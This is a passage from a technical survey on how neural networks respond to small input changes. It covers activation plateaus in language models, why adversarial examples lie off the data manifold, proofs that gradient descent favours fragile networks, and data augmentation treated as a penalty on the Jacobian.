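"Near the data" is harder to interpret for token vectors than for images. A slightly darker photograph is still a possible photograph, but a point halfway between the vectors for "cat" and "dog" does not correspond to any text. A small ball around a token's vector may contain no other token's vector. Robustness inside the ball is therefore weak evidence of robustness to spelling mistakes or paraphrases, which replace whole tokens and can move the input much farther.

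Researchers can also study the vectors that a language model computes internally. These activations depend on the surrounding text, so they can take far more values than there are tokens. Here, "near the data" means close to the activations that real text produces.

### Stable regions in language models

A transformer's residual stream is the vector it passes from layer to layer at each position, to which every layer adds its output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) compared points near the data in this space with points away from it. They rotated GPT-2's activations on real text, and random vectors with the same mean and covariance as those activations, in random directions and measured how much the next-token predictions changed.

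The predictions barely changed around real activations until the rotation reached about 40°, but they began to change immediately around random vectors. This is the closest parallel in language models to Novak and colleagues' finding. Confident outputs are unlikely to be the only cause, because the difference also appeared in the activations of a late layer, before softmax.

The report describes early results and warns that they may have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on vectors that never occur in normal use.

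Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one real activation to another. In one example, the activations came from two prompts that differed only in the last word, one ending in "the street was very" and the other in "the street was in". The researchers replaced the activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two and recorded how far the last layer's activation moved. It moved little when the mixture was close to either original activation, and jumped in between. They call the areas where it moved little stable regions.

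A repeat of this experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the output changed almost evenly along the path between each pair. The jump in output became sharper with more training and in larger models, so stable regions result from training and not just from the architecture.

Stable regions are much larger than linear regions. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of units switched in the last layer of a small Qwen2 model, but the output appeared to make only one large jump, so most of the switches had little visible effect on it. This supports Gamba and colleagues' objection that the number of linear regions is a poor measure of nonlinearity.

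For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both prompts lie in the same stable region. However, their curves plot the change as a fraction of the total difference between the two outputs, so a curve can be straight whether that total is small or large.

### How the layers produce plateaus

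In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) investigated which parts of GPT-2 Large create these flat areas. The plateaus became flatter, and the jumps between them sharper, with each layer the activation passed through. When they fixed the outputs of the MLP blocks at their average values along the path, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs instead had little effect.

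Small effects in each layer can add up. Suppose, for example, that every layer transforms the position $\alpha$ between two activations according to $g(\alpha) = 3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$, which is flat at 0 and 1 and steepest at $0.5$. A point at $0.3$ moves to $0.216$ after one layer, $0.120$ after two and $0.040$ after three. A point at $0.5$ stays where it is. After several layers, most starting points end up close to 0 or 1, and only those in a narrow range around $0.5$ remain in between.

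Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the Frobenius norm of each MLP block's input-output Jacobian. The norm rose sharply at the edge of a plateau, where units also switched more often over a given distance. Steepness and boundary density peak in the same place here, as they do between images of different classes in Novak and colleagues' experiments. The evidence comes from one model and mainly from individual pairs of prompts.

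### Robustness depends on the direction

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception, but they did not specify which Gemma model they tested, and the two studies used different methods.

The newer study tested whether a plateau is equally wide in every direction. The researchers found directions with a clear meaning by averaging the differences in activations between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated activations toward one of these directions, or toward a mixture of two, until the change in a late layer crossed a threshold.

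Suppose that the activation has moved by $v_1$ along one direction and $v_2$ along the other, and that $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances at which each direction alone reaches the threshold. The researchers fitted the edge of the plateau with

$$\left(\frac{v_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{v_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $r_1 = r_2$ and $p = 2$, the edge is a circle, and a mixture reaches the threshold at the same distance as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, a mixture can go farther before reaching the threshold. The median $p$ was $2.30$ for the meaningful directions and $2.02$ for random ones. With $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture can go about 5% farther than a single direction. The effect is small, but it appeared in all six models.

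The most responsive directions also changed the models' predictions up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. Testing only random directions can therefore make a language model look more robust to a deliberately chosen change than it is.

One possible explanation is error correction. If a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, the features must overlap and interfere. The model would then need to suppress small amounts of interference while still responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard their results as consistent with this explanation, but they also consider that real activations may lie near a lower-dimensional manifold and that later layers may move slightly displaced activations back toward it. Their experiments do not rule out either explanation.

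## Why do adversarial examples still lie close to training points?

A network can respond weakly to almost every small change to an image and still misclassify the image after one particular small change. This difference between random and chosen directions explains much of how a network can have low sensitivity near the data and still have adversarial examples close to the same images. It doesn't explain why training leaves directions in which the network's output changes sharply, when flatter functions could fit the same data.

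### Random steps and the worst step

A step of fixed length $r$ in a random direction $u$ has a mean square of $r^2/d$ in each of the $d$ input values. The earlier calculation for Gaussian noise therefore also gives the mean squared response to a small step of this kind, with $r^2/d$ in place of $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J r u\|^2 = \frac{r^2\,\|J\|_F^2}{d}.$$

The root-mean-square response is $r\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$. In the worst direction the response is $r\|J\|_2$, where $\|J\|_2$ is the spectral norm, so the worst step has a larger effect than a typical random step by a factor of

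$$\sqrt d\;\frac{\|J\|_2}{\|J\|_F}.$$

This factor depends on how many directions the Jacobian responds to. A matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by factors $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, called its singular values. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The spectral norm is $s_1$, and the squared Frobenius norm is $s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots$.

With ten classes, the softmax probabilities always sum to one, so the ten rows of their Jacobian sum to zero. Any nine rows then determine the tenth, and the rank is at most nine. The squared Frobenius norm therefore lies between $s_1^2$ and $9s_1^2$, which gives

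$$\sqrt{d/9} \;\le\; \sqrt d\;\frac{\|J\|_2}{\|J\|_F} \;\le\; \sqrt d.$$

| Images | Input values | Classes | Worst step compared with a random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 9 to 28 times |
| CIFAR-10, cropped | 1,728 | 10 | 14 to 42 times |
| CIFAR-10, full size | 3,072 | 10 | 18 to 55 times |

The lower end applies if the probabilities respond equally strongly to nine directions, and the upper end if they respond to only one. Walker and colleagues measure where a network falls between these extremes with the effective rank, $r = \|J\|_F^2/\|J\|_2^2$, which they compute for the logits. The factor is $\sqrt{d/r}$.

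The factor is always $\sqrt d$ for the lead of one class over another, because the lead is a single number with a single gradient. Suppose that the correct class leads by 5 on a full-size CIFAR-10 image, and that the gradient of this lead has length 10. A step of length $0.5$ against the gradient produces a tie. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading this step evenly would change each value by about two of the 256 brightness levels. A random step of the same length typically changes the lead by only $0.09$.

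The same factor applies to any differentiable function, trained or not. Adversarial examples can therefore exist nearby even when average sensitivity is low, but the factor alone is not enough to determine how near they are.

### From a point to a ball

The Jacobian describes an infinitesimal step, while an attacker can move anywhere in a ball of finite radius. Suppose that the correct class's lead, at a distance $t$ from an image in some direction, is

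$$1 - 100\max(t - 0.1,\, 0).$$

The slope at the image is zero, yet the predicted class changes at $t = 0.11$. A ReLU network can compute this function with a single unit that switches on at $t = 0.1$.

Softmax can make a nearby boundary seem distant even if no unit switches. When we multiplied the logits of the worked example by ten, class A's probability at $(0.5, 0.25)$ rose to $0.9994$. Its gradient there has length $0.0124$, so a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, where the probability falls to one half, is about 40. The true distance is $0.335$. The estimate fails because the gradient grows as the network becomes less certain, and at the boundary it is about 450 times as long as at the starting point.

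The ellipses of Novak and colleagues cover finite distances, but each one passes through an image along a single direction. On MNIST, there are 783 perpendicular directions in which an attacker could move away from the image, and the attacker does not have to move toward another training image.

### Changes on and off the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked which of these directions adversarial examples take. They built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked convolutional networks and then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example.

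The closest point was almost always the original test image, so the adversarial examples had left the manifold in a nearly perpendicular direction. The result was the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, although the manifold there was only an approximation based on each image's 50 nearest neighbors.

Geometry explains part of this. If the manifold has ten dimensions and the images have 784 pixels, a random step has on average only $10/784$, or 1.3%, of its squared length along the manifold. Random noise therefore also leaves the manifold almost perpendicularly, yet the network tolerates it fairly well, so the slopes that an attacker uses must be concentrated in a few of the many off-manifold directions.

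Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. They used a generative network that turns a short code into an image, and changed the code instead of the pixels. These examples were much harder to find and involved meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, whereas ordinary perturbations looked like noise.

In experiments with 250 to 40,000 training images, more data improved test accuracy and robustness on the manifold but had no clear effect on robustness to ordinary adversarial examples. This limits what we can infer from the link between a low Jacobian norm and good generalization. A network may generalize better because it handles realistic variation better, without becoming harder to attack.

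*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found a similar division in an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary between the classes, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to the manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the remaining ones were near the true boundary.

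*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks restricted to the data manifold can also be powerful, and that adversarial training mostly addresses off-manifold directions.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that off-manifold slopes can survive training simply because the data never affect them. They study the network

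$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

whose sign gives the predicted class. The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. Gradient descent trains the vectors $w_i$, whose entries start as Gaussian values with variance $1/d$. All the training data lie in a flat subspace with $\ell$ fewer dimensions than the input space.

For any training example $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a multiple of $x$. Every update therefore lies in the data subspace, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to it, $\hat w_i$, keeps its random initial value. At a point in the subspace where $k$ units are on, the off-subspace part of the output's gradient is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over those units. Each $\hat w_i$ has a squared length of about $\ell/d$, so this part of the gradient has a length of about

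$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}}.$$

Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times this value, with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$.

Suppose that MNIST images lay entirely in the subspace spanned by the 153 directions that contain 95% of their variance, so that $\ell = 631$. With half the units on, the off-subspace slope would be about $0.63$. In a network without biases, the slope along the image is the output divided by the image's length, which is $5/28 \approx 0.18$ for an output of 5. The function would therefore be about three and a half times as steep off the subspace as along the image.

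By a linear estimate, an off-subspace step of length 8 would cancel this output, while a random step of the same length would typically change it by only about $0.2$. The off-subspace step is more than a quarter of the image's length, so it is not tiny. It becomes smaller relative to the image as the number of inputs $d$ grows, because the image's length grows like $\sqrt d$, while the output needed for a low loss grows much more slowly.

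Melamed and colleagues prove separately that the class changes, because a steep slope at one point does not guarantee a change farther along. They find a single off-subspace direction along which moving one way or the other changes the class of any point in the subspace. But the proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most three hidden units in the MNIST example. They describe this as a limitation of their proof technique.

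They also ran experiments that went beyond the proof, training three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the networks more robust to off-subspace and unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed their robustness to attacks within the subspace.

Weight decay also helps, because it shrinks the parts of the weights that the training data don't affect. With learning rate $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies these parts by $1 - \eta\lambda$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, about 8% of their initial size remains after 50,000 steps.

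This mechanism fits Walker and colleagues' point about the part of the Jacobian at right angles to a training image, which also receives no gradient from the loss at that image. It may also have contributed to the correlation Novak and colleagues found, since their networks started with weights between half and eight times the usual size. Larger initial weights could leave more slope off the manifold and separately worsen generalization.

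Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, and whether the result extends to curved manifolds is an open problem.

### Could a network be robust instead?

Adversarial examples near training points are a failure of training only if some network could fit the data robustly. The distance between classes limits how robust such a network can be. Let $\epsilon$ be half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. A continuous function can give the correct label everywhere within a fixed radius of every training point only if that radius is smaller than $\epsilon$.

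In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) show that ReLU networks can achieve any radius below this limit. The number of parameters they need depends on the ratio $\rho$ of the radius to $\epsilon$. For $N$ training points with $d$ inputs, robustness requires essentially no extra parameters if $\rho$ is below $1/(5N\sqrt d)$, but this threshold is less than one ten-millionth for the full CIFAR-10 training set. If $\rho$ is above $1/(5\sqrt d)$, $N d^2 \rho^4$ parameters are enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

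These results concern the training points and the hardest possible datasets, so we cannot infer from them how large a network must be to be robust on new images. But they do show that ReLU networks can represent robust solutions.

A fixed radius may also be too small in some places. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give an example with four points. Two points on the left with different labels are $0.2$ apart, and two others on the right are $1.1$ apart. A straight boundary through the middle of the left pair is correct everywhere within $0.1$ of each point, but it also passes $0.1$ from one of the points on the right, where there is room for a much larger margin. They therefore propose a radius that depends on the distance to the nearest point with a different label.

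### Gradient descent can choose the fragile solution

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show how training can fail to find a robust solution even when one exists. Their simplest example has $d$ training points, where $x_i$ is $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The first half of the points are labeled $+1$ and the rest $-1$.

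Two networks with $d$ hidden units fit these points exactly. In both, unit $j$ responds to point $x_j$, and its contribution has the sign of that point's label, $y_j$:

$$N_{\text{robust}}(x) = \sum_j y_j \max\!\Big(\frac{2\,x_j\cdot x}{d} - 1,\; 0\Big), \qquad N_{\text{fragile}}(x) = \sum_j y_j \max\!\Big(\frac{x_j\cdot x}{d},\; 0\Big).$$

In the robust network, each training point switches on only its own unit and lies $\sqrt d/2$ from the boundary of every other unit, while in the fragile network, each training point lies exactly on the boundaries of all the other units. An attacker can take a positive point in the fragile network and move it slightly toward all the negative points at once. Every negative unit then switches on a little, and together they reverse the prediction. This takes a step of length $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, however large $d$ is.

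For $d = 784$, the two networks compare as follows:

| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 1,572 | 785 |
| Length of the output's gradient near a training point | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Typical change from a random step of length 2.83 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Largest change from a step of length 2.83 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The output at each training point is $1$ or $-1$, so a change of $0.06$ is minor and a change of $2$ reverses the prediction. The fragile network would look stable in a test with random noise.

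The fragile network has smaller weights, and this is what gradient descent favors. Vardi and colleagues analyze gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under logistic or exponential loss. Once a two-layer ReLU network classifies all its training points correctly, gradient flow approaches solutions related to this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

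Training need not reach the minimum, but its limit satisfies the KKT conditions, which hold at any minimum and sometimes at other points. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for suitable data, every network satisfying these conditions is fragile, whatever its width and initial weights. A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, changes the network's prediction on every training point.

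The data must meet strict conditions. All points have length $\sqrt d$, both classes make up a substantial share, and if $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two points, there can be at most

$$\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

of them. With 3,072 inputs, this allows 1,024 points even if all of them are perpendicular to each other. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and many of them resemble one another.

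In experiments with up to 1,000 inputs, Vardi and colleagues found the same fragility in datasets far larger than the theorem allows. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect. The points and labels were random, so the networks had no pattern to learn and could only memorize. The width result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that wide image classifiers are often less sensitive.

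### Clusters and averaged features

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to data with a pattern that networks can learn. Their data form clusters whose points share a label, and the cluster centers are nearly perpendicular and have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. They prove that gradient flow finds a network that classifies new points correctly but has adversarial examples close to them. The assumptions allow many training points but few clusters. For $d = 3{,}072$, they allow at most nine, even if the centers are exactly perpendicular and each cluster has a radius of about 1.

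*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes ordinary gradient descent step by step, starting from small weights, in a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. The training data form clusters whose centers are exactly perpendicular. A robust network would use separate units for separate clusters, but gradient descent makes each unit's weights approach an average of the cluster centers.

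A short calculation shows why averaging is fragile. Write $\mu_j$ for the center of cluster $j$, and suppose that the network's output near $\mu_1$, a positive cluster, is proportional to $v \cdot x$ with

$$v = \sum_{j=1}^k y_j\,\mu_j.$$

At $\mu_1$ this product is $\mu_1\cdot\mu_1 = d$, because the other centers are perpendicular to $\mu_1$. The vector $v$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so moving a distance $t$ against it lowers the product by $t\sqrt{kd}$. The output reaches zero at

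$$t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{d/k}.$$

For ten clusters and 3,072 inputs, this distance is $17.5$. The midpoint between two cluster centers is $39.2$ from each, so a much more robust boundary is possible. The attack works because it combines a little evidence against every positive cluster with a little for every negative one.

Li and colleagues also prove that more detailed labels remove the problem in this setting. If the network learns to identify the individual clusters and we then combine its answers into two classes, its robustness reaches order $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible. More detailed labels also improved robustness in their experiments on real images.

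### How this fits with the explanations for flatness

Several explanations for flatness near the data also rely on a preference for small weights. But in Vardi and colleagues' example, this preference leads to the steeper, more fragile network. The robust network has a tenth of the slope but requires twice the sum of squared weights, mainly because of its biases. Penalizing the Jacobian instead of the weights would favor the robust network.

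The robust network also matches Walker and colleagues' description of an ideal classifier. Its gradient at each training point $x_i$ is $2y_i x_i/d$, which is parallel to $x_i$. But their constraint applies to the Jacobian and the offset at the data, not to the network's parameters.

The proofs of fragility also leave out one source of flatness. Ma and Ying derive a limit on curvature from the learning rate, but this limit disappears under gradient flow, which Frei and colleagues study, because its steps are infinitely small. Li and colleagues use the whole training set at every step, so their result, like that of Frei and colleagues, doesn't include the noise of small batches. Ordinary training could therefore produce less fragile networks than these proofs suggest.

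The proofs are also consistent with Humayun and colleagues' finding that adversarial accuracy rises late in training. In this theory, a network counts as fragile if a perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ can change its prediction. A network could become considerably more robust during training and still be fragile by this definition.

### Errors under random noise

Average and worst-case robustness may be more closely connected than this contrast suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as we should expect, given how often networks misclassify noisy images.

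Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat, so that all errors lie beyond a plane at distance $D$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel also has standard deviation $\sigma$ in the direction of the plane. The share of noisy images that cross it is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

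$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If $\sigma = 0.1$ and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy images, the distance to the nearest error is $D = 0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$. With 3,072 inputs, the noise has a typical length of $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$, so a typical noisy image is about 24 times as far away as the nearest error. With three inputs, the typical length would be only $0.17$, less than the distance to the nearest error.

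Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produces a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to that predicted for a flat boundary, so the nearby errors do not require an unusually shaped boundary.

This links the two kinds of robustness more closely. With a flat boundary, $D$ is the lead of the correct class divided by the slope of that lead, and the same ratio determines the error rate under noise. But this link doesn't explain why the ratio is so small compared with the distance between real images of different classes, which the work on gradient descent addresses. It also requires noise large enough to cause errors, whereas the Jacobian norm measures sensitivity to infinitesimal noise.

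Ford and colleagues link noise to adversarial examples using the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for error sets of any shape. If the error rate under noise is $\mu < \tfrac12$, then at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This theorem concerns the noisy images, so the original image could still be far from any error. For example, one adversarially trained MNIST network withstands small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does not handle noise better.

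Errors can also be closer than the flat-boundary estimate predicts. An ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle, which gives an estimated distance of $0.246$ to an error. An attack aimed at that class found an error at $0.189$, but an attack allowed to choose any wrong class found one at $0.024$.

If the boundary is flat, ruling out errors within a distance of $0.5$ requires an error rate below $\Phi(-5)$ at $\sigma = 0.1$, or about one in 3.5 million noisy copies. A test with a few thousand copies could easily find no errors even if there is an adversarial example at that distance.

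## How does data augmentation change robustness, and how far does its effect reach?

Data augmentation mainly makes a network less sensitive to the kinds of change it applies. Training on shifted images makes the network's output change less when an image is shifted, but the output can still change sharply in most other directions. Augmentation can therefore halve the error rate on corrupted photographs and still give almost no protection against adversarial attacks.

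### Pairs of networks with and without augmentation

In their smaller sweep, Novak and colleagues trained each network on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, keeping all other settings the same. The augmentation shifted each image by up to 4 pixels horizontally and vertically, wrapped pixels that fell off one edge around to the opposite edge, and flipped the image left to right half the time. The augmented networks had smaller generalization gaps, lower Jacobian norms and fewer transitions than their unaugmented counterparts.

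In the other paired comparisons, both networks had to reach 100% training accuracy. Novak and colleagues dropped this condition here because few augmented networks met it. With shifts of whole pixels, each image has $9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162$ versions, including the original. A network that trains mostly on the others can misclassify some originals. Lower training accuracy narrows the generalization gap even if test accuracy stays the same, so the researchers also compared test accuracy and found that every augmented network did better than its partner.

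The drop in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Transitions are counted along a path through horizontally shifted copies of a test image, so the counts measure robustness to a change that was part of the augmented networks' training. The Jacobian norm covers all directions, but it uses softmax probabilities, so it also falls when fewer test images get uncertain predictions, which is likely for a network with higher test accuracy.

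### Augmentation as a penalty on the Jacobian

Suppose that a network $f$ trains with squared loss on altered inputs $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small random change with mean zero. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the averages of the products $\delta_j\delta_k$. For small changes $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta$, so the expected loss is about

$$\|f(x)-y\|^2 + 2\,(f(x)-y)\cdot J\,\mathbb{E}[\delta] + \mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2.$$

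The middle term is zero because $\delta$ has mean zero. Writing out the last term gives $\sum_{i,j,k} J_{ij}J_{ik}\Sigma_{jk}$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\delta)-y\|^2 \approx \|f(x)-y\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}(J\Sigma J^\top).$$

Training on altered copies is thus roughly the same as training on the originals with a penalty on the Jacobian. A fuller expansion also contains the error $f(x) - y$ multiplied by the function's curvature. This term disappears once the network fits the image. It also disappears inside a linear region of a ReLU network, where the curvature is zero.

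If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every input value, the penalty is $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. In a linear model, this penalizes the squared weights, which is known as ridge or Tikhonov regularization. Bishop showed this equivalence in 1995.

Most augmentations don't move an image equally in all directions. Let $q_1, q_2, \dots$ be the perpendicular directions in which $\Sigma$ has variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ (its eigenvectors and eigenvalues). The penalty is then

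$$\operatorname{Tr}(J\Sigma J^\top) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\|J q_k\|^2.$$

Augmentation penalizes the network's slope in each direction in proportion to the augmentation's variance there. A direction that the augmentation never uses has $\lambda_k = 0$, so the network can be arbitrarily steep along it without penalty.

At $(0.5, 0.25)$ in the worked example, the logit Jacobian has diagonal entries $2$ and $1$. Noise with variance $0.0001$ in each input gives a penalty of $0.0001 \times (4 + 1) = 0.0005$. If we put all the variance into $x_2$, the penalty is $0.0002 \times 1 = 0.0002$, and it would be the same even if the slope along $x_1$ were $200$ instead of $2$.

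In *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022) derive this penalty exactly for linear regression. Their formula replaces the original image with the average of all its altered copies, which for random shifts is a blurred version of the image. For nonlinear networks and small changes, they recover TangentProp, a method from 1991 that penalizes a network's derivatives along chosen transformations.

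Some augmentations can also do harm. If we set each pixel to zero with 10% probability, the variance of pixel $j$ is $0.09\,x_j^2$, so the penalty on the model's slope with respect to a pixel grows with the pixel's brightness and is zero for black pixels. In *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) find that augmentation in linear models changes the relative weight of different features in the data, which can improve or worsen generalization. The risk is greater when a large model predicts numbers than when it predicts classes, because a classifier only needs the correct class to have the highest score.

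### A few directions out of thousands

The augmentation that Novak and colleagues used gives 162 versions of a CIFAR-10 image, which differ from the original in at most 161 independent directions. A full-size image has 3,072 input values, so the augmentation covers at most about 5% of the directions around each image. Balestriero and colleagues counted the directions that common transformations cover for an image with 38,988 values. The number was small even for strong transformations and grew only linearly with their strength.

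Ghosh and Thiery (2021), in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, write that shifts, rotations and changes of scale vary the data along far fewer dimensions than the data manifold has. They recommend richer augmentations, such as elastic deformations and nonlinear changes of brightness. They expect little from Gaussian noise, because it perturbs the data in every direction regardless of the manifold's shape.

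Even these richer augmentations mostly keep an image recognizable, so they do little to directly constrain how the network behaves in the off-manifold directions where many adversarial examples lie.

The penalty is only an approximation, and for shifts it quickly becomes inaccurate. For example, a pattern of stripes with brightness $\sin(2\pi u/8)$ at position $u$ repeats every 8 pixels, so a shift of 4 pixels turns it into its negative. The true change is $-2\sin(2\pi u/8)$, but the linear estimate is $-4 \cdot \tfrac{2\pi}{8}\cos(2\pi u/8) = -\pi\cos(2\pi u/8)$, which is orthogonal to the true change. Ghosh and Thiery likewise point out that for images in general, the linear estimate is poor unless the shift is extremely small.

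Unlike a penalty on the Jacobian, real augmentation can give the network the correct label at points several pixels away from the original that follow the curve of the manifold. But whole-pixel shifts only constrain the outputs at the shifted copies, not the slopes at or between them.

Training also has to include enough augmented copies of each image. Balestriero and colleagues needed between 1,000 and 10,000 samples to accurately estimate the expected loss for a single $64 \times 64$ image under random shifts. A linear model on MNIST needed at least 50 copies per image, even with thousands of images. Novak and colleagues trained their networks for $2^{18}$ steps with 256 images per step, or about 1,340 copies of each CIFAR-10 image. Each of an image's 162 versions therefore appeared about eight times on average.

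### Augmentation need not flatten the logits

Novak and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, which weakens the penalty for confident networks. With two classes, write $m = z_A - z_B$ for the lead of the correct class. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its second derivative with respect to $m$ is $p_A p_B$. Within a linear region, small random changes therefore raise the expected loss by about

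$$\tfrac12\,p_A\,p_B\,\nabla m^\top \Sigma\,\nabla m.$$

At $(0.5, 0.25)$, the gradient of the lead is $(2, -1)$ and $p_A p_B$ is $0.218$, so Gaussian noise adds a penalty of $0.545\,\sigma^2$. Multiplying both logits by ten raises the squared gradient from $5$ to $500$ but lowers $p_A p_B$ to $0.00055$, so the penalty falls to $0.138\,\sigma^2$, about a quarter of its earlier value.

Measurements of the logits fit this calculation. LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, trained convolutional networks (CNNs) and ResNets with the same kind of augmentation, namely shifts of up to 4 pixels and horizontal flips. They measured the norm of the logit Jacobian together with a new quantity, rugosity, which describes how much the slope itself changes near an image:

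$$\text{rugosity} = d\;\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{J(x+\varepsilon u) - J(x)}{\varepsilon}\right\|^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector along the data manifold, $d$ is the manifold's dimension, and the average is over all images. A steep function has zero rugosity if its slope is the same everywhere.

In the worked example, the Jacobian does not change within the triangle. The step from $(0.5, 0.25)$ to $(0.8, 0.45)$ crosses a boundary and changes the Jacobian by a matrix of norm $2$. The step has length $0.36$, so the Jacobian changes by $5.5$ per unit of distance.

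The table gives the results at the test images, without and with augmentation. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Network | Dataset | Logit Jacobian norm | Rugosity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | MNIST | 33.2 → 6.8 | 0.036 → 0.074 | 99.6% → 99.6% |
| CNN | SVHN | 63.3 → 103.2 | 0.022 → 0.019 | 95.6% → 95.5% |
| CNN | CIFAR-10 | 102 → 138 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 87.4% → 91.7% |
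| ResNet | MNIST | 23.7 → 17.8 | 0.20 → 0.016 | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| ResNet | SVHN | 47.8 → 56.5 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 93.9% → 94.1% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 105.4 → 107.8 | 0.50 → 0.12 | 84.9% → 91.0% |

Augmentation lowered the logit norm on MNIST but raised it on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Novak and colleagues found a lower softmax norm on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, so some of that drop may come from more confident outputs rather than flatter logits. The comparison is indirect because they used fully connected networks.

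Rugosity fell by a factor of four or more in every ResNet in the table, but it did not fall consistently in the CNNs. It also predicts accuracy poorly. On SVHN, the ResNet's rugosity fell by a factor of nine, but its accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the CNN's accuracy rose by more than four percentage points with almost no change in rugosity.

LeJeune and colleagues then penalized rugosity directly, using shifts of up to 2 pixels. Rugosity fell and the networks still fit their training images almost perfectly, but test accuracy did not generally improve, and a stronger penalty lowered accuracy.

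One possible reason is that low rugosity allows the logits to change steadily as an image shifts, until another class has the highest logit. Augmentation prevents this by giving the shifted copies the original label. The result is also consistent with the theory behind the penalty. LeJeune and colleagues prove that the loss on augmented data is at most the ordinary loss plus several terms, one of which grows with rugosity, but reducing that term of the upper bound doesn't necessarily reduce the loss itself.

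### Penalizing the Jacobian directly

The penalty that Hoffman and colleagues put on the logit Jacobian has the same effect as training on a very small amount of noise in every direction. Computing the Frobenius norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network per class. To avoid this, they draw a random vector $v$ of length one in the output space and use

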